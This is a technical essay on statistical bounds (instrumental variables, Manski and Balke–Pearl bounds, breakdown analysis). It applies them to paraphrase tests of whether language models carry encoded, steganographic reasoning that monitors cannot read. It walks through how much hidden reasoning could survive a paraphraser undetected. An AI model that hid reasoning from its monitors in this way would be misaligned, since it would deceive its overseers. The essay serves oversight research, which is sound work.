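The upper bound on τ depends on a floor, the lowest accuracy the model could fall to if it lost the code in every text. An obvious choice is the model's accuracy without any reasoning. With a floor of 30%, τ can't exceed 80 − 30 = 50 points, so the range is 4 to 50 points.

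This floor assumes that a model whose code has been erased does at least as well as one that wrote no reasoning. That is usually reasonable because the visible steps remain. But damaged reasoning can be worse than none, as fully enciphered maths solutions were in the cipher experiment.

The floor should also come from the same problems and marking scheme as the other runs. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger marked the empty-scratchpad baseline slightly more leniently than the other runs. Consistent marking would lower that floor a little and raise the upper end of the range.

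A range of 4 to 50 points is wide, but under these assumptions a 4-point drop still shows that encoded reasoning contributes at least 4 points, however weak the paraphraser was. A drop of zero would not show that encoded reasoning contributes nothing, because the upper end of the range would still be 50 points.

### Adding a lower limit on the fraction

Now suppose researchers are confident that π is at least some value π_L. Since C = δ/π and π lies between π_L and 1, the complier effect must satisfy:

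δ ≤ C ≤ δ/π_L

With a 4-point drop and π_L = 0.4, C is between 4 and 10 points. Roger's five-times argument has the same form, with a gap of 1.4 points and π_L = 0.2, so C is between 1.4 and 7 points.

The 7 is also an upper limit for all texts if the surviving codes contribute no more, on average, than the broken ones (S ≤ C). Without that assumption, the only limit on S is how far accuracy on the surviving texts could fall:

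τ ≤ δ + (1 − π_L) × (largest possible loss in a surviving text)

If those texts could each lose 50 points, the upper end is 1.4 + 0.8 × 50 = 41.4 points. With no information about π, it would be 50. Learning that the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of the codes therefore lowers the upper end by less than 9 points. Assuming that S is no larger than C lowers it by another 34, to Roger's 7 points, so his bound is low mostly because of an assumption about texts that the paraphraser didn't affect.

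### When researchers can see which texts broke

When researchers plant a code, they know which paraphrases broke it. Manski showed in 1990 what can be learned from such data about an average effect when some units never receive the treatment. His method treats unobserved results as missing data, like the answers of people whom survey interviewers couldn't find.

In the running example, 40% of the paraphrases have broken codes, and the model scores 70% on those and 80% on the rest. The bounds take three steps:

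1. With working codes, accuracy over all texts is 80%, because the researchers ran every original.
2. With broken codes, the researchers know the accuracy for only 40% of the texts. These contribute 0.4 × 70 = 28 points to the average. The other 60% could score anything from 0% to 100%, so the average is between 28% and 88%.
3. Subtracting gives a full-erasure effect between 80 − 88 = −8 and 80 − 28 = 52 points.

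If breaking the code never helps, the surviving texts can't score more than 80% without it, which raises the lower end of the range to 4. If they also can't score below 30%, the upper end is 4 + 0.6 × 50 = 34. Assuming S equals C would reduce the range to a single value, 10.

With an instrument, Manski's method finds a range for accuracy from each condition separately and keeps only the overlap. If the ranges don't overlap, an assumption is false. The paraphrases alone imply that accuracy with working codes is between 48% and 88%, since 60% of them have working codes and those score 80%. The originals' 80% falls inside that range. If the originals had scored 90%, researchers would know that paraphrasing affected accuracy in some way other than by breaking codes.

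Balke and Pearl (1996), in *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, give the tightest bounds on the average effect for any experiment with random assignment and imperfect compliance. These bounds can be narrower than Manski's when there are defiers, which may happen when researchers compare two paraphrasers. When the comparison is with untouched originals, both methods give the same bounds, −8 to 52, because nothing in the data limits how the texts whose codes survived would do if those codes were broken.

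Researchers often have a value for π but can't tell which texts had their code broken, because they measured π on a planted code and measured the drop on the model's own reasoning. MRCIEU's *bpbounds* package, which computes the Balke–Pearl bounds, also covers the case where the outcome and the treatment are measured in separate studies. The table compares the three situations for the running example. Its middle column assumes that the planted code breaks as often as the unknown one.

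| Assumptions | π unknown | π = 40%, texts not identified | Broken texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion only | −16 to 80 | −16 to 64 | −8 to 52 |
| Breaking the code also never helps | 4 to 80 | 4 to 64 | 4 to 52 |
| Accuracy also stays at 30% or above | 4 to 50 | 4 to 46 | 4 to 34 |

Identifying the texts whose codes were broken lowers the upper bound because researchers can then measure the model's accuracy on the rest. If they know only that 60% of the codes survived, the model could be getting all of those texts right, so its accuracy on them could fall by as much as 70 points before reaching the 30% floor. If they find that it scores 80% on those texts, its accuracy can fall by at most 50 points.

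Information about the problems can narrow the range further. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, use background characteristics to tighten bounds of this kind. In a paraphrase test, the obvious characteristic is difficulty. Suppose the surviving texts come mostly from easier problems, on which the model scores 45% without reasoning. Then each of those texts can lose at most 35 points, and the upper end falls from 34 to 4 + 0.6 × 35 = 25 points. Researchers can measure accuracy without reasoning on exactly those problems, so this is a cheap improvement. (*Adding covariates to bounds* warns that some published bounds are wider than the available information requires.)

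### When the labels are unreliable

When the code is unknown, researchers might build a detector to guess which paraphrases lost encoded information, perhaps by asking a language model to judge each one, but some of its labels would be wrong. Economists face the same problem with surveys, where people misreport their own treatment. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (Ura, 2015) cites an estimate that the 1990 US census had a 17.7% false positive rate for doctoral degrees.

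Ura studies what can be learned from an instrument when errors in the recorded treatment may be related to the outcome. The complier effect has the same sign as the overall drop and is at least as large, because compliers can't exceed 100% of the population. A lower limit on the share of compliers gives an upper limit on the size of the effect.

Suppose a detector never flags a working code, and flags 80% of broken codes when the model still answers correctly but only 20% when the model answers wrongly, perhaps because badly garbled texts cause both to fail. In the running example, it flags 24.8% of the paraphrases, although 40% have broken codes. Dividing the 4-point drop by 0.248 gives 16.1 points, well above the true effect of 10. Ura proves that, under the paper's assumptions, dividing by the measured fraction can overstate the size of the complier effect but never understate it.

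Using flags and answers together gives a better limit. The share of texts that are both unflagged and correctly answered is 80% for the originals and 53.6% for the paraphrases. Texts with surviving codes count equally towards both figures, so texts with broken codes must make up at least the difference, 26.4% of all texts. The complier effect is then at most 4/0.264 = 15.2 points. Ura's general rule uses the largest such difference across all combinations of flags and outcomes, known as the total variation distance.

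Additional measurements can raise this lower limit on π, even if their errors are related. Suppose each text also has a follow-up question that depends on the same code. If the share of texts that are unflagged and have both answers correct falls by 30 points, at least 30% of the codes broke, and the complier effect is at most 13.3 points.

All of this assumes that the detector's mistakes don't depend on whether a text is a paraphrase, except through the code. This is a demanding condition, because a detector that responds to stiff wording would flag paraphrases whose codes still work, making π look too large and the code's contribution too small. Ura also derives bounds without this condition, but they use only the outcomes. If the only outcome is one right or wrong answer per text, the guaranteed fraction broken equals the drop, 4%, and the upper bound on the code's contribution is 100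 points.

Running each text many times would give a better bound. If the model's true success rate changes in 25% of texts, exclusion implies that at least 25% of the codes broke, so the complier effect is at most 16 points. Researchers would have to allow for chance, for instance by measuring how much success rates differ between two batches of runs on the same originals. The method also counts every side effect as a broken code, so it depends heavily on exclusion.

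Later papers extend this approach to other quantities and designs. *Partial Identification of Marginal Treatment Effects with discrete instruments and misreported treatment* (2021) uses the same distance to study effects for people on the margin of taking a treatment. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) considers studies in which groups start treatment at different times and the recorded start dates may be wrong. There is now also a literature on AI-made labels, including *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns treatments labelled by AI when effects differ.

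### When surviving texts may also be damaged

In 1995, Horowitz and Manski studied contaminated data, where at most a known share of the observations comes from the wrong population and nobody can tell which ones. For the paraphrase test, the population of interest is the texts with broken codes. The other texts are contamination, and paraphrasing may have changed their results in any way.

Suppose researchers run each text once in its original form and once paraphrased. After paraphrasing, the answer goes from right to wrong in 9% of texts, goes from wrong to right in 5%, and doesn't change in 86%, so the net drop is the usual 4 points. At least 40% of the texts have broken codes. The average drop among those texts is largest if they include every text that got worse and none that got better, which gives 9/40, or 22.5 points. It is smallest if they include every text that got better and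 none that got worse, which gives −5/40, or −12.5 points.

Contaminated-data bounds therefore give both ends of the range for the total drop in texts with broken codes, without assuming that the other texts are undamaged. The range is wide, from −12.5 to 22.5 points, whereas exclusion gave at most 10. That drop includes any side effect in the broken texts, so the range isn't for the code's contribution alone.

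*Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) derives bounds for trials where only one of exclusion and monotonicity holds. One of these bounds is on a direct effect of assignment with the treatment held fixed, which in a paraphrase test would be a side effect of paraphrasing.

### What the shape of the response adds

The bounds so far assume that each code is either working or broken. If the paraphraser removes part of the code from every text, the range depends on how accuracy falls as more of the code is removed. In 1997, Manski showed how to use assumptions about the shape of such a response without choosing an exact curve. Molinari explains that these assumptions often come from economic theory, such as the assumption that people buy less of something as its price rises.

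Suppose the paraphraser removes 40% of the code from every text and accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. As before, exclusion holds and the floor is 30%.

| Assumption about accuracy as more of the code is lost | Range for τ |
|---|---|
| It never rises | 4 to 50 |
| It also falls slowly at first, then faster (concave) | 10 to 50 |
| It also falls fast at first, then more slowly (convex) | 4 to 10 |
| It falls in a straight line | 10 |

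The monotone assumption in the first row gives the lower bound, δ. If the curve is concave, the first 40% of the damage causes at most 40% of the total loss, so 4 ≤ 0.4 × τ and τ is at least 10. If the curve is convex, the first 40% causes at least 40% of the loss, so τ is at most 10. The ratio δ/π is therefore a lower bound on τ when the curve is concave and an upper bound when it is convex.

Roger needs an upper limit on τ, so knowing that π is at least 20% helps only if the response is convex or straight. If it is concave, τ is at least δ/π, and a lower limit on π doesn't narrow the range. An upper limit on π would narrow it, but by raising the minimum contribution. If the paraphraser removed at most 20% of the code, a gap of 1.4 points would mean that encoded reasoning contributes at least 7 points.

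In the cipher experiment, the curve was concave when the larger model tracked a coin and convex when it looked for a planted phrase. So researchers can't assume a curve is convex just because they need an upper limit.

A second paraphraser can improve the lower limit. Suppose a stronger one removes 80% of the code and accuracy falls to 60%. Removing the second 40% lowers accuracy by 16 points, four times as much as removing the first 40%. If the accuracy curve is concave, removing the last 20% must lower accuracy by at least half of those 16 points, so τ is at least 20 + 8 = 28. Unless the curve is convex, the upper limit still comes from the floor.

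### How weak could Roger's paraphraser have been?

Breakdown analysis starts from a conclusion and asks how far the assumptions can weaken before the conclusion no longer follows. For Roger's experiment, a natural conclusion to test is that encoded reasoning contributes less than half of a 50-point gain, or 25 points. If δ/π equals τ, this holds as long as:

1.4/π < 25, so π > 1.4/25 = 5.6%

This argument looks much better than the original because it requires only that the paraphraser broke more than about 6% of the link, not that it broke 20%. But the calculation still assumes that the true gap is exactly 1.4 points, that paraphrasing has no side effects, that surviving codes contribute as much as broken ones did, and that accuracy falls linearly with the fraction broken.

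Allowing for sampling error raises the required fraction. If the two scores are independent, the gap's standard error is about 1.4 points, so the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.4 + 1.96 × 1.4, or about 4.2 points. Dividing by 25 gives a required fraction of 17%, just under Roger's 20%. If retraining each model on the same data changed its score by a further point or so, the gap's standard error would be 2 points and the required fraction 21%.

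**Side effects.** If paraphrasing also lowers accuracy by γ points through any other route, the condition becomes (δ − γ)/π < 25. If the paraphrases are tidier and easier to learn from, and this adds a point (γ = −1), the required fraction is 10% with the observed gap and 21% with the upper end of its interval. If the side effect is instead a loss of 2 points, as with the milder prompt for the Sentinel in the loan experiment, it is larger than the observed gap, but the upper end of the interval still gives a required fraction of 9%.

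**Unequal contributions.** Let the surviving codes contribute k times as much as the broken ones, so that S = k × C. Then:

τ = δ × (1 + k × (1 − π)/π)

At Roger's 20%, this stays below 25 points as long as k is less than 4.2, which is a fairly comfortable margin. With a gap of 4.2 points, though, k has to be less than 1.25, so the conclusion fails if the surviving codes are even a third more useful than the broken ones.

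If every text loses some of its code, the result depends on the code's redundancy. For a code that records each message in three places and uses the majority, the required fraction is 20%, which is also Roger's floor. With five places, it is 31%. For an arbitrary concave curve, no fraction below 100% is enough, because the last piece of code could be the one that matters.

The table collects the required fractions, changing one condition at a time:

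| Condition | Gap of 1.4 points | Gap of 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 6% | 17% |
| Paraphrasing costs 1 point by another route | 2% | 13% |
| Paraphrasing adds 1 point by another route | 10% | 21% |
| Surviving codes contribute twice as much | 11% | 29% |
| Surviving codes contribute five times as much | 23% | 50% |
| Surviving codes contribute up to 50 points each | 53% | 58% |
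| Each message is recorded in three places | 20% | 36% |
| Each message is recorded in five places | 31% | 46% |

With the observed gap, Roger's 20% still holds under most of the milder changes. If the gap could be 4.2 points, it holds only if no other assumption fails or if paraphrasing harms the text. Small problems also add up. Suppose paraphrasing breaks exactly 20% of the codes, the gap is 4.2 points, paraphrasing itself adds 1 point, and the surviving codes contribute on average one and a half times as much as the broken ones did. Encoded reasoning then contributes 36 points, almost three-quarters of the gain.

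The 25-point limit is a choice. For a limit of 10 points, paraphrasing would have to break at least 14% of the encoded reasoning with the observed gap and 42% with the larger one, even if every other condition holds.

Because Roger used the distillation form, all the required fractions also assume that the fine-tuned copy loses performance in line with the damage to its training texts. If the copy can instead learn the whole code from partly damaged texts, the required fraction is whatever level of damage prevents that, which nobody has measured.

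### Comparing the required fractions with planted codes

The measurements in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* give some idea of which fractions are realistic. For the milder prompt, adapted from Roger's, three of the six fractions exceed 5.6%, two exceed 17%, and one exceeds 53%. The smallest fraction above 5.6% is 8%, and it is uncertain because the decoder's accuracy for that code varied between training runs by enough to shift the fraction by about 4 percentage points.

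The stronger prompt did better, with five of its six fractions above 5.6%, four above 17%, and three above 53%. A fourth, at 52%, is too close to the 53% threshold to call. A future test that used a paraphraser this strong and again found a gap of about 1.4 points would rule out a large contribution from most codes like these, but it would need its own estimate of the side effect.

When the paraphraser is known to break most codes of a certain kind, a small gap limits how much those codes can contribute, and the table gives a rough idea of the limit. Anwar and colleagues call the paraphrase test a poor way to evaluate encoded reasoning, because both a drop and the absence of one have two explanations. That seems too strong for codes in formatting and word choice.

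The criticism is fair for codes in the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing barely changes. If paraphrasing breaks none of such a code, even a very small gap can't rule out a contribution from it. Roger acknowledged this in the discussion under the original post, calling encoding in meaning the greater worry, and guessed that current models did as little of it as they did encoding in syntax. The guess may be right, but the 1.4-point gap is not evidence for it.

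Anthropic's later test on Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't report a gap, so its breakdown point can only be approximate. If the two models had the same AIME score, each with a standard error of 2.3 points, the upper end of the interval for the gap would be 6.4 points. Ruling out a contribution of 25 points or more from encoded reasoning would then require the fraction broken to be at least 26%, assuming every other condition holds. Anthropic's description of the information as "largely erased" implies a much higher fraction, and planting a few codes in the same transcripts would show whether that description is right.
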